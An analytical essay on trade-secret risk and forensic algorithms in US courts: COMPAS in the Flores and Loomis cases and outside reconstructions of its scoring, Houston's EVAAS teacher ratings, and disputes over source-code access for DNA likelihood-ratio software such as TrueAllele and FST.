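As far as the public record shows, Flores never reached a judgment on COMPAS. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Flores v. Stanford*, records that the court told the parties in February 2023 to discuss a settlement, and that they were still in mediation that May. WRVO's *NY state proposes new rule that could make parole easier for juvenile* (2025) described the lawsuit as ongoing in September 2025. In 2019, Judge Vincent Briccetti found only that the claims were plausible enough to continue, although WRVO reported that he had ruled the parole process for these prisoners unconstitutional.

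By then the state was proposing a change that it said would help settle the case. Gavin (2025) reported in *State Parole Board Would Consider Brain Development in Release of Minors* that the parole board voted unanimously in July 2025 to propose rules giving "great weight" to the characteristics of youth. The parties may have settled since.

The proposal does not appear to affect COMPAS. A public comment by the Correctional Association of New York (2025), which monitors the state's prisons, lists the sections that would change, and the list does not include the one requiring the board to consider risk scores. Commissioners could therefore have to treat youth as a reason for release while reading a risk score that youth may have raised. New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) raised a related worry about the new rules. Someone with a sentence of nine years to life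 can come before the board at 26 or younger, and the centre wanted the rules to state that nobody should lose their chance of release for being too young to have fully matured.

Nothing that Rudin may have learned from the formula seems to have become public. In June 2022, eight months after McCarthy had cleared her to see it, the plaintiffs filed a new complaint in which they still called COMPAS "a black box" and made their main claims about age "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but do not know first-hand. The protective orders barred the lawyers from putting the material in a public filing, so Rudin may have found something that they could not include. A prisoner in another state with the same question about age would still have to begin again.

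### Should criminal courts recognize a trade-secret privilege?

Flores was a civil suit, which helped the plaintiffs. Civil courts let each side demand almost anything relevant to its claims, and McCarthy cited a 1979 US Supreme Court decision that trade secrets have no absolute protection from disclosure. She also quoted an appeal court that described showing them only to the other side's lawyers as "a routine feature" of civil cases. Some companies, including makers of DNA-analysis software, have sought stronger protection in criminal cases by claiming a privilege, which is a right to withhold relevant evidence. The evidence codes of California and some other states include a privilege for trade secrets, but California's does not apply if it would cause injustice.

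The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should refuse to recognize this privilege. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a firm's ideas unfairly, and a defendant is rarely a competitor. Defendants already have to show that evidence is relevant before a court will order anyone to produce it, and a protective order can deal with the remaining risk of a leak. Wexler expects that adding a privilege would tempt companies to claim more secrecy than they need. She also objects that it would signal to defendants that the state values a company's property above their freedom.

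Patent lawsuits are a good test of whether protective orders work, because the two sides are often competitors. A company that claims another copied its invention usually needs to see how the other's product works, so courts routinely order the accused company to produce its source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model protective order for such cases. The opposing side's experts read the code on a secured computer in a room without an internet connection and may print only limited portions. It is difficult to see why Northpointe could not show a formula to a defendant's expert on similar terms.

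Wexler has the stronger argument, because even companies with a lot to lose from disclosure can usually get the protection they need without refusing it entirely. One possible objection is that a prisoner, unlike a patent litigant, has no money to lose by breaking the rules. But the prisoner need not see the material, as Flores shows, and lawyers and experts have careers to protect. A vendor might also stop selling to courts if it had to defend its secrets repeatedly. This would be a real expense for a small company, though judges could reduce it by reusing the same terms or accepting one expert's report in several cases.

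Ending the trade secret privilege would not by itself have given Loomis the formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he could be sentenced without seeing it, so nobody had to invoke the privilege to keep it from him. He would also have needed a right to demand the formula at sentencing, money for an expert, and a judge willing to wait. Even with a court order in their favour, Flores's lawyers took more than seven months to get permission to show the formula to someone who could read it.

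## COMPAS from outside: what researchers learned without the formula

Flores's lawyers needed a court order to see the weights in COMPAS, but Northpointe had already published the outline of its violence score in a guide for practitioners. With a number added to each weight, the equation is:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

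The two age terms have minus signs, so a defendant who is older now, or was older when first arrested, gets a lower score. The other three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire answers. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker count nine items for history of violence, 12 for vocation and education, and five for history of noncompliance. (Rudin later became the plaintiffs' expert in Flores.) The items cover, for example, past violent offences, how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and whether he was on probation or parole at the time of the offence. COMPAS converts the raw score to a ten-point scale, on which scores up to four are low, five to seven medium, and eight or more high.

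The guide states which items belong to which subscale, but not how COMPAS combines them or how large the weights are.

COMPAS has often seemed more complicated than this because the full questionnaire has 137 items. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk tools, mentions questions about parents who have been in prison and friends who take illegal drugs. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) says that most items measure what help an offender needs, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". That count treats a whole subscale as one input, and the violence score uses up to 26 separate answers. Still, anyone who had the weights and the subscale rules could calculate a raw score by hand. The pretrial scale is also a weighted sum, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). So if these descriptions are roughly right, COMPAS's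 risk scores are secret but not complex.

### Scores and later arrests in Broward County

Florida's open-records law let outsiders test COMPAS scores without the formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how the news organization obtained scores for 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. The reporters matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records to find out who had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. This was an outcome test, which compares a system's decisions with what happened, or across groups, without looking inside the system.

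The main comparison covers 7,214 people whom the reporters could follow for two years. ProPublica treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk". Its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a higher-risk score among people with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share with a low score among people with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
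| Share with a new arrest among people with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Share with a new arrest overall | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |

Black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

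equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased. The company's defence rested partly on predictive parity, the idea that a given label should mean the same risk whatever the person's race. By that standard COMPAS does fairly well, since 63% and 59% are close.

Both sides were reading the same data correctly. Their measures gave different results mainly because Black and white defendants had different rates of new arrests. Suppose COMPAS had worked for Black defendants as it did for white ones, giving a higher-risk score to 52% of the people who went on to have a new arrest and being right about 59% of the people it flagged. It would then have flagged 994 of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, and wrongly flagged 687 of the 1,795 without one. The false-alarm rate would be 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants,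 even though a higher-risk score would be right equally often for both groups.

No disclosure could settle which measure should count. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about the first row of the table, while a judge looking at a score needs the third. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of new crimes because they depend partly on where the police look, and neither side's measure corrects for that.

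ProPublica's figures are also relevant to Loomis's complaint about how COMPAS handled sex. The published equation does not include sex, and Broward County did not use the separate test that Northpointe offers for women. Among people with high scores, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, so ignoring sex made women in Broward look riskier than they were. We cannot tell from this how Wisconsin's version treated Loomis.

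### How Rudin and colleagues isolated the effect of age

ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, earlier offences and later arrests, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. The secrecy of the formula seriously weakened this analysis, because ProPublica had to guess how COMPAS treats age. It divided defendants into three groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and ignored age differences within each group.

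Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, used the same Broward data to test which facts best predict the violence score. Age alone accounted for 57% of the variation in scores among 4,020 defendants, while all the criminal-history variables together accounted for only about 20%. But the data did not include defendants' answers about jobs or schooling. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledged that if young defendants are more often unemployed, some of the apparent effect of age could be an effect of unemployment.

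Rudin and colleagues found a way to isolate what age contributes to a COMPAS score without seeing anyone's answers about work. Their method can be shown on a chart of raw score against age, with a dot for each defendant. According to the published equation, only the two age terms can lower a score, and every other term can only add to it. The lowest dot at each age should therefore belong to someone arrested for the first time who gave the least risky answer to everything else, and that person's score should consist of the age terms alone. A line through the lowest dots then shows what age contributes.

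This line bends, although it would be straight if the published equation were exact. Each extra year lowers the raw violence score by about 0.205 points up to the age of 22, by 0.070 until about 34, by 0.040 until about 48, and by 0.026 after that. A year at 20 lowers the score almost eight times as much as a year at 50. ProPublica's youngest group therefore combined people whose scores differed considerably because of age alone. Black defendants in the data were also younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so an effect of age can appear as an effect of race in a regression that handles age badly.

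The curve comes close to what Flores's lawyers wanted to know, and it was published a year before the court ordered Northpointe to produce its models. By this estimate, a 26-year-old scores about 1.4 points more than a 56-year-old with an equally clean record. That is a large difference, since the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was 0.86 points in Stevenson and Slobogin's sample. But a parole board in New York could easily have dismissed the curve, because it describes people awaiting trial in one Florida county and Rudin and colleagues themselves call it a conjecture.

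The method requires that, for most ages, at least one person gave the least risky answers throughout. The researchers could check this only for the subscales they had data on, and they fitted the violence curve to just 92 people. If hardly any 19-year-olds have a steady job and a finished education, even the lowest scores at that age include some points for vocation and education, and the curve overstates how much youth adds to the score.

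### What the reconstruction could not recover

After subtracting the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues tried to explain the rest of each score with the defendant's criminal record, but it explained surprisingly little. The violence score seemed to depend slightly on history of violence, and they detected no effect of history of noncompliance or age at first arrest. They had none of the 12 survey answers about vocation and education, and none of the ten about drugs and alcohol that go into the general score. COMPAS may rely more on these answers than on criminal history, which would be troubling, since they reflect poverty and a defendant can lie about them. Or the public records may have been too messy to reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history.

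Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote a reply, and *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) responded to it. Northpointe called the equation "clearly informal" and said that explaining how the model transforms its variables was beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners. "It is an equation!" Rudin and colleagues answered. Their argument is stronger. The company did not say that the curve was wrong, and its reply makes most sense if COMPAS does transform age in a similar way. A practitioner who took the guide's equation literally would have misunderstood how the score treats a 19-year-old.

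Two of the company's other objections were stronger. It pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers redid part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Northpointe also noted that when the researchers tested whether any effect of age remained after their subtraction, they left age at first arrest in the models they ran "without age". Many defendants' age is close to their age at first arrest, so the test was less informative than it looked. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

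Their conclusion about race needs similar caution. They used criminal history to try to predict what was left of the general score, first without the defendant's race and then with it. Adding race reduced the typical error of their simplest model only from 0.573 to 0.562 points. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. This inference undermines ProPublica's regression but does not change the error rates in the table. It is also a hypothesis about the formula, and Northpointe could have confirmed or refuted it by publishing a page of numbers.

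### Untrained people and a two-variable model

Researchers can also test whether the secret formula predicts anything that a simpler method would miss. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, including sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right. On average, they were right 62% of the time and COMPAS was right 65% of the time, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). (Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Software Biased and No Better Human Behavior Prediction* gives 67% for the untrained people, which is their accuracy when a majority vote decides each case.) Neither figure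 is impressive, since someone who always guessed "no" would have been right about half the time.

Dressel and Farid also built a regression model with only two inputs, age and the total number of previous convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the model performed almost identically to COMPAS in accuracy and bias.

The finding about untrained people has held up only in part. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But when they asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants had a new arrest, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people who got no feedback only 60%. Participants kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. Judges rarely learn what became of the people they sentenced, so their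 situation is probably closer to the second experiment. (The 89% is less of an achievement than it sounds, because a rule that predicts no violent arrests at all does equally well.)

The finding about simple models has held up better. Lin and colleagues fitted their own regression to the few facts that participants saw. It was right 68% of the time in the original setting, slightly more often than COMPAS, and matched COMPAS on violent crime. equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their small model on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. That is a real danger for models with many inputs, but a model with only two is unlikely to overfit thousands of cases. The company also argued that the result confirmed COMPAS's quality, because its accuracy met the usual standard for risk tools. That may be true, but it is hard to justify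 keeping a formula secret from defendants when it predicts no better than age and a count of convictions.

### A rule short enough to memorize

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Rudin and colleagues say that such models predict reoffending in the Broward data as accurately as COMPAS does, and they print an example that a computer found by searching through possible rules. It predicts a new arrest if any of these is true:

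1. The defendant is a man aged 19 or 20.
2. The defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The defendant has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

If a 21-year-old man's file lists two prior offences, the rule predicts an arrest because line 2 applies. He is too old for line 1 and has too few offences for line 3. If one of the two offences belongs to someone else with the same name, he has only one prior offence, so no line applies and the prediction changes. He can show this to a judge in a minute, without an expert.

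He can also challenge the rule itself. If he were 23 with the same two offences, it would predict no arrest, and it is hard to believe that one birthday makes so much difference. As printed, the rule also treats a man of 19 as a risk but not a man of 18. Rudin and colleagues offer it as an example of a model that people can criticize because they can see what it does, and do not recommend that anyone use it.

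Such a rule is less useful than COMPAS to an agency that has to choose whom to supervise most closely, because it gives only a yes or no, while COMPAS sorts people into ten levels. Adding information can also improve that kind of ranking, as Lin and colleagues found when they added ten facts about matters such as work and drug use to their models for another risk tool. But a regression with 15 inputs is still a sum that anyone can check, so this finding supports a longer public formula, not a secret one.

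Simple models don't get rid of the racial gap either. Rudin and colleagues tested a very crude rule, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false-alarm rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. But everyone can see that this rule's gap comes from age, and can argue about whether a court should hold youth against a defendant.

### Glenn Rodríguez and the error he could not prove mattered

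Outside studies are least useful for individual cases. Rudin and colleagues found people with long records and very low violence scores, including a man with 22 arrests and a score of one. They argue that this should be impossible unless someone entered the wrong data or left something out, because nothing in the published equation except age can lower a score. That is plausible for some of these cases. But ProPublica, whose data they used, had found wrong matches between scores and criminal records in 3.75% of a random sample, which would be about 270 of the 7,214 people in the data. Some of the strange cases may therefore pair one person's score with another person's record. Finding out which explanation is right would require the original answer sheets, even if the complete formula were public.

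Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, had his COMPAS answer sheet, and he noticed a mistake on it after a parole board had turned him down. He could point to the wrong answer, but he could not show that it had changed his score because he did not know how much the answer counted, and the refusal stood. Rebecca Wexler, the critic of the trade-secret privilege, wrote about his case in 2017, and Rudin and colleagues retell it.

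An outsider cannot know whether the wrong answer raised Rodríguez's score from low to high or made no difference, so Rudin and colleagues claim too much when they call the score "miscalculated". The Wisconsin court had reassured Loomis that he could check his answers and correct them. Rodríguez's case shows that this does little to protect someone who finds the mistake after the decision and then has to prove that it mattered.

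The obstacle was secrecy, not complexity. If each point on one subscale adds 0.3 to the raw score, anyone who knows this can subtract 0.3 and look up the result. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the scoring method has to be public. For Rodríguez's immediate problem, however, it would have been enough for an official to rerun the software with the right answer and tell him both scores. Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has full access to their variables, logic and scoring. If that is true, the state could have answered his question without revealing any weights.

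### Should transparency come before fairness?

Rudin and colleagues want courts and researchers to put transparency first, since people can hardly agree on whether a score is fair without knowing what it does. Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, agrees that transparency is fundamental but doubts that a simple public formula is enough, because the algorithm only informs the decision and nobody has written down an equation for the rest of it. In Flores, for example, the parole board refused plaintiffs who had favourable scores.

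She also argues that a simple model may not make it easier to detect bias that comes from unrepresentative data. In her examples, a study of a health-care algorithm and one of face-analysis software, simple statistics about the results were enough to reveal obvious unfairness. ProPublica's table also needed only scores and arrest records. ProPublica could establish without the formula that the errors fell unequally, but to explain why with a regression, it had to make an assumption about the formula that was probably wrong. Rudin and colleagues suspect that ProPublica chose COMPAS because it was secret, and that the story would have looked different if everyone had known that the score was a simple function of age and criminal history.

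Chouldechova's third worry is that insisting on simplicity could sacrifice other kinds of fairness. Rudin and colleagues reply that many different models usually predict about equally well on the same data, so a designer can look among them for one that is both simple and fair. The Broward results support them on accuracy and simplicity. Fairness is harder to achieve, because as long as two groups have different arrest rates, even the best model generally can't give both groups the same false-alarm rate and also make a high score mean the same thing for each. Someone has to choose which to equalize, and that choice is easier to contest if the formula is public.

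Northpointe may have been moving toward disclosing its model. Rudin and colleagues wrote in March 2020 that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, which would protect the invention without hiding it. But the following year, Northpointe was still fighting in the Flores lawsuit to keep the formula from Rudin.

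## Houston teacher scores and DNA software: code that is both secret and hard to check

Anyone with the COMPAS weights could have calculated a score by hand. In two other American disputes, the formula alone would not have been enough. A Houston teacher who wanted to check her rating also needed the test results of other teachers' pupils. A New Jersey defendant facing evidence from DNA software needed someone to examine its 170,000 lines of code. In both cases the code was also a trade secret.

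### How EVAAS scored Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District judged teachers partly by their pupils' progress on standardized tests. It paid the software company SAS to measure this with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model designed to isolate each teacher's contribution. From 2012 to 2014, pupil performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

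The teachers' union sued in 2014. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined the calculation in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). EVAAS compares the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. Dividing the difference by its standard error (roughly, how far chance alone might move it) gives an index, which the district sorted into five ratings. An index between −1 and 1 meant "no detectable difference" from the average, and anything below −2 meant "well below" it.

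Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils across the state improve by an average of 10 points and one teacher's pupils by 7, with a standard error of 1.5. Her index is −3 ÷ 1.5 = −2.00, which just keeps her out of the lowest rating. Suppose also that the state average covers 1,000 classes of equal size, and that a data-entry mistake adds 15 points to the growth of a class she doesn't teach. The state average rises by 0.015 points, her index falls to −2.01, and she drops into the lowest rating.

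SAS's real calculation has many more layers, but the district confirmed that teachers' scores depend on one another. In a list of frequently asked questions, it said it would not recalculate a score after finding a mistake because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, the district would have to pay again, and every other teacher's report might change. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". The phrase is a little strong, because most single mistakes would change other scores only slightly. But the district reported scores to two decimal places and attached serious consequences to the cut-offs. In 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

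### What the teachers' expert could not reproduce

SAS withheld its code and methods from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. A teacher received a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to her, and the share of their teaching that the district attributed to her. One witness for the district said teachers could try to calculate their own scores but would not get the same answers.

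The teachers' expert, Jesse Rothstein, had far more access to the computer code than any teacher did. He could explain how a raw score became an index, and he pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 did not differ meaningfully. But he could not reproduce the scores. He testified that doing so would have required the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions that SAS still kept secret.

His failure shows that partial access is of little use when a calculation has many layers. If the expert does not know, say, how the software treats a pupil who missed last year's test, all his later steps may be wrong. His failure does not prove that EVAAS was too complex for a specialist with full access. Even with the complete code, a teacher could not have checked her score, because it depended on test results from across the state and she could look up, at most, pupils at her own school.

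### The ruling and the settlement

Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, using its own method and the right data, from the question of whether the score measures good teaching. The teachers did much better on the first question.

The teachers relied on *Banks*, a 1982 case in which a federal appeal court reinstated two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. The court held that due process required a chance to retest the samples, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not a substitute. Smith applied the same principle in May 2017 and ruled that Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

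The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been less demanding in Loomis, where it was enough that the defendant could check his own answers. Like Wisconsin, Houston argued that the score was only one factor. Smith did not believe that anyone hearing a teacher's case could freely ignore the number the district used to define ineffective teachers.

The judge did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that if a public agency bases important decisions on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. This gives the vendor no reason to complain and makes the agency that chose the product bear the consequences of the secrecy.

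The teachers lost on the question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and Rothstein had conceded fairly good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and teachers' effects on test results. Smith also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection. A crude score could therefore have survived the legal challenge if teachers had been able to verify it.

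The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, it also agreed to set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. A statement reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) says that, in practice, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

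So the teachers won without anyone learning how EVAAS worked. The settlement did less for teachers who had already left. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end over low scores, and all of them had resigned, retired or accepted another post. The lawsuit did not ask for damages.

### From a mixed DNA sample to a likelihood ratio

DNA software calculates numbers that tie suspects to murder weapons, using samples that human analysts cannot interpret. A prosecutor is less willing to give up such a number than a school district is to give up a teacher's score.

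A laboratory compares DNA at standard places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a person has two alleles, one from each parent, which can differ in how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats. The laboratory copies these stretches millions of times, sorts the copies by length and draws a chart with a peak for each length. If all the DNA came from one person, the chart has at most two peaks at each locus, and an analyst can compare them with the suspect's alleles.

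DNA from a gun that several people have touched is much harder to interpret. Two people may share an allele, so their peaks merge. The copying process creates small false peaks beside the real ones. When there is very little DNA, a real allele may not show up, or a stray fragment may add a false one. Often nobody can tell how many people contributed DNA.

Probabilistic genotyping software tries out the combinations of alleles that might explain the chart, as ISHI News' *Building STRmix™ from the Ground Up* describes. It uses a model of how peaks behave to calculate how well each combination fits. Then it compares two hypotheses in a likelihood ratio:

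likelihood ratio = probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of these peaks if an unrelated stranger did

Take an invented case with one locus and two contributors. The gun's owner has alleles 12 and 14. The swab shows peaks at 12, 14 and 15, and the peak at 12 is taller than the owner's DNA alone would explain. If no allele is missing, the second person must have one of three pairs:

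| Second person's alleles | Share of population | Fit with the peaks | Share × fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 15 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| 15 and 15 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 14 and 15 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The suspect has 12 and 15, so the top of the ratio is 0.80. The bottom is the sum of the last column, 0.034, because a stranger might have any of the three pairs. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.034, or about 23.5. If ten independent loci each gave the same ratio, the software would multiply the ten ratios and report about 52 trillion.

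The fits come from the programmers' model. If a slightly different model gave 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, the ratio at each locus would be 20, and the total would fall to about 10 trillion. A jury would probably treat the two totals alike, but with a weaker sample, the same kind of change could matter a great deal.

The result is also easy to misread. In *U.S. v. Kevin Johnson*, a federal gun case in New York, the city's own software gave a ratio of 156 for one pistol. This means the peaks were 156 times more probable if Johnson had contributed than if he had not, not that he was 156 times more likely than anyone else to have contributed. If 10,000 people could equally well have left the DNA, a ratio of 156 would mean the probability that Johnson did was only about 1.5%. Even judges who have studied the software make this mistake. In the Pickett case, New Jersey's appeal court described the ratio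 as comparing the probability that the suspect contributed with the probability that someone else did.

### Pickett and Ellis: access to TrueAllele

TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, had been used in more than 850 criminal cases over 20 years, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Crime laboratories that used it had never seen its source code, and neither had the researchers who wrote the peer-reviewed studies supporting it.

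In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Traditional DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the DNA on the guns was not good enough for that method. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver as well but did not link Ferrara to anything.

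At the time, New Jersey required a hearing on whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted a new method. Mark Perlin, the co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the state. Before questioning him, the defence asked for the source code.

Perlin replied that nobody needed it. He said the program had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical text, and estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years to finish (17,000 hours, at 2,000 hours a year). Cybergenetics was still willing to show the code, on strict terms. One defence expert could look at it on an isolated computer, at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on camera. The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to give them to the company. Any breach would bring an automatic penalty of $1,000,000.

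The company later dropped some conditions, including the surrender of notes, but kept the penalty. The most useful objection from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, was that he could not run the code. A reviewer tests a large program in parts rather than reading it from beginning to end. She might find the code that handles missing alleles, feed it test values and compare the output with the published mathematics. Perlin's estimate probably exaggerates the time needed for that kind of review, but it is much more realistic for someone who can only read the code and take notes by hand.

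The trial judge sided with the state, but in February 2021 the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. The judges reasoned that if reading the code took eight years, as Perlin had estimated, a supervised visit was not a meaningful review. They compared his terms with the Northern District of California's model order for patent cases, which has no automatic financial penalty. The defence would get the code under a protective order, along with records of tests, known bugs and changes.

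The judges were also unimpressed by the evidence that TrueAllele worked. The state cited 36 validation studies, which tested the program on DNA samples. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of these and advised on the seventh. Eighteen other courts had refused access to the code, but they had largely relied on Perlin's testimony, the same studies and each other's rulings. None of these courts had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

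Under the ruling, a defendant can get the code only by showing a specific need for it. The court thought Adams's detailed declaration had shown one.

Just over three weeks later, Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania followed *Pickett* in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). She wrote that the DNA evidence was plainly central to the case. Cybergenetics had told the court that it would not disclose the code, but Ambrose refused to quash the part of the defence's subpoena that sought it and told the two sides to agree on a protective order. Defence experts reviewed the code, but the case ended when Ellis pleaded guilty, and no finding about TrueAllele became public.

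### What outsiders found in other programs

The best argument for these orders came from New York, where the city's medical examiner had used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), since 2010. When Adams reviewed its code in Johnson's case, he found a function that discarded data. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* notes that the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and publications. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the judge's protective order barred Adams from discussing the code until she lifted it in 2017 at ProPublica's request.

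FST added up the population frequencies of the alleles at each locus. If the total exceeded 97%, it left the locus out of the calculation without notifying the user. Almost anyone's alleles would fit such a locus, but a suspect's might still fit the peaks badly, and FST then discarded evidence in his favour.

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) found that 104 of 439 samples triggered the function, which skewed results towards falsely including people whose DNA was not in the sample. *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool* (2020) used a purpose-built near copy of FST and found that dropping a locus with six peaks favoured the suspect on average, while dropping one with five peaks did the opposite. So the function did not always harm defendants, but the laboratory had still given courts an incorrect account of how it calculated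 the evidence.

The Pickett judges handled their second example, STRmix, much less carefully. They wrote that independent analysts had reviewed its code and found it had produced false results in 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. The team behind the program, STRmix (2021), answered that laboratory analysts had noticed the error while using the software, and that the laboratory had reissued 24 statements, some with an unchanged ratio, all before the cases came to court. The team's account is more convincing, because the judges acknowledged elsewhere in the opinion that testing had found STRmix's errors first, and the newspaper article they cited reported that the ratio in a prominent murder case appeared not to have changed.

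### Can validation studies replace code review?

Perlin answered demands for code by saying, in Cybergenetics' *Pennsylvania court ruling denies source code discovery request* (2016), that scientists test programs on real data and "do not read source code text".

A laboratory can mix the DNA of known people, run the software, and count how often it links someone who was not in the mixture or misses someone who was. This test will reveal a model that routinely mistakes false peaks for real alleles. Someone reading the code may miss the problem, because the programmers may have correctly implemented a bad model. Perlin's 2014 study with the Virginia Department of Forensic Science found that TrueAllele had a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. That is good evidence against any fault that often incriminates innocent people.

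Tests are more likely to miss rare faults. STRmix's developers reviewed more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand and found the Queensland error in 22. At that rate, a study of 100 samples would have only about a 10% chance of encountering it. The researchers might not recognize it even then, because a mixture has no true likelihood ratio to compare the result with. In one Pennsylvania case, three methods gave ratios of 13,000, 23 million and 189 billion for the same contributor. The methods used different amounts of the data, so this doesn't prove that any of them made a mistake, but it makes an abnormal ratio hard to spot.

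Researchers can partly check the size of a ratio by comparing DNA samples with people who did not contribute to them. If the model is right, such a person should get a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most one of every 1,000 comparisons. Nobody can run enough comparisons to check a ratio in the trillions this way. Perlin later estimated an error rate of one in 146 trillion for one such result, but an estimate that small has to come from the model, so it cannot show that the model or the code is correct.

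A study also provides little evidence about changes that programmers make to the software afterward. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) examined such changes in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*. In Pickett, the technology group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on the evidence was newer than every validation study the state had cited. Keeping a change log and repeating the tests on the new version both help.

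Code review found FST's undisclosed function, the kind of fault it is best at finding. Someone who saw only the results might have noticed a strange ratio but would not have known that the program had dropped a locus. Code review has done worse with ordinary programming errors. By 2021, STRmix's developers had counted 14 in released versions. Outside reviewers had found none of them, even though three outside inspections took place while some of the errors were in the code. These figures are a real problem for the view that seeing the code is enough, although they come from the vendor, and a few short inspections are a poor test of what a thorough one could find.

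Users or the STRmix team noticed three of the 14 errors because results looked odd. They found the other 11 by parallel calculation, in which someone works out an intermediate step separately and compares the answer with the program's. Rothstein had tried something similar in Houston, but he had only final scores and did not know all the steps. To check DNA software this way, an outsider needs the intermediate results and a precise description of the method, but may not need all the code.

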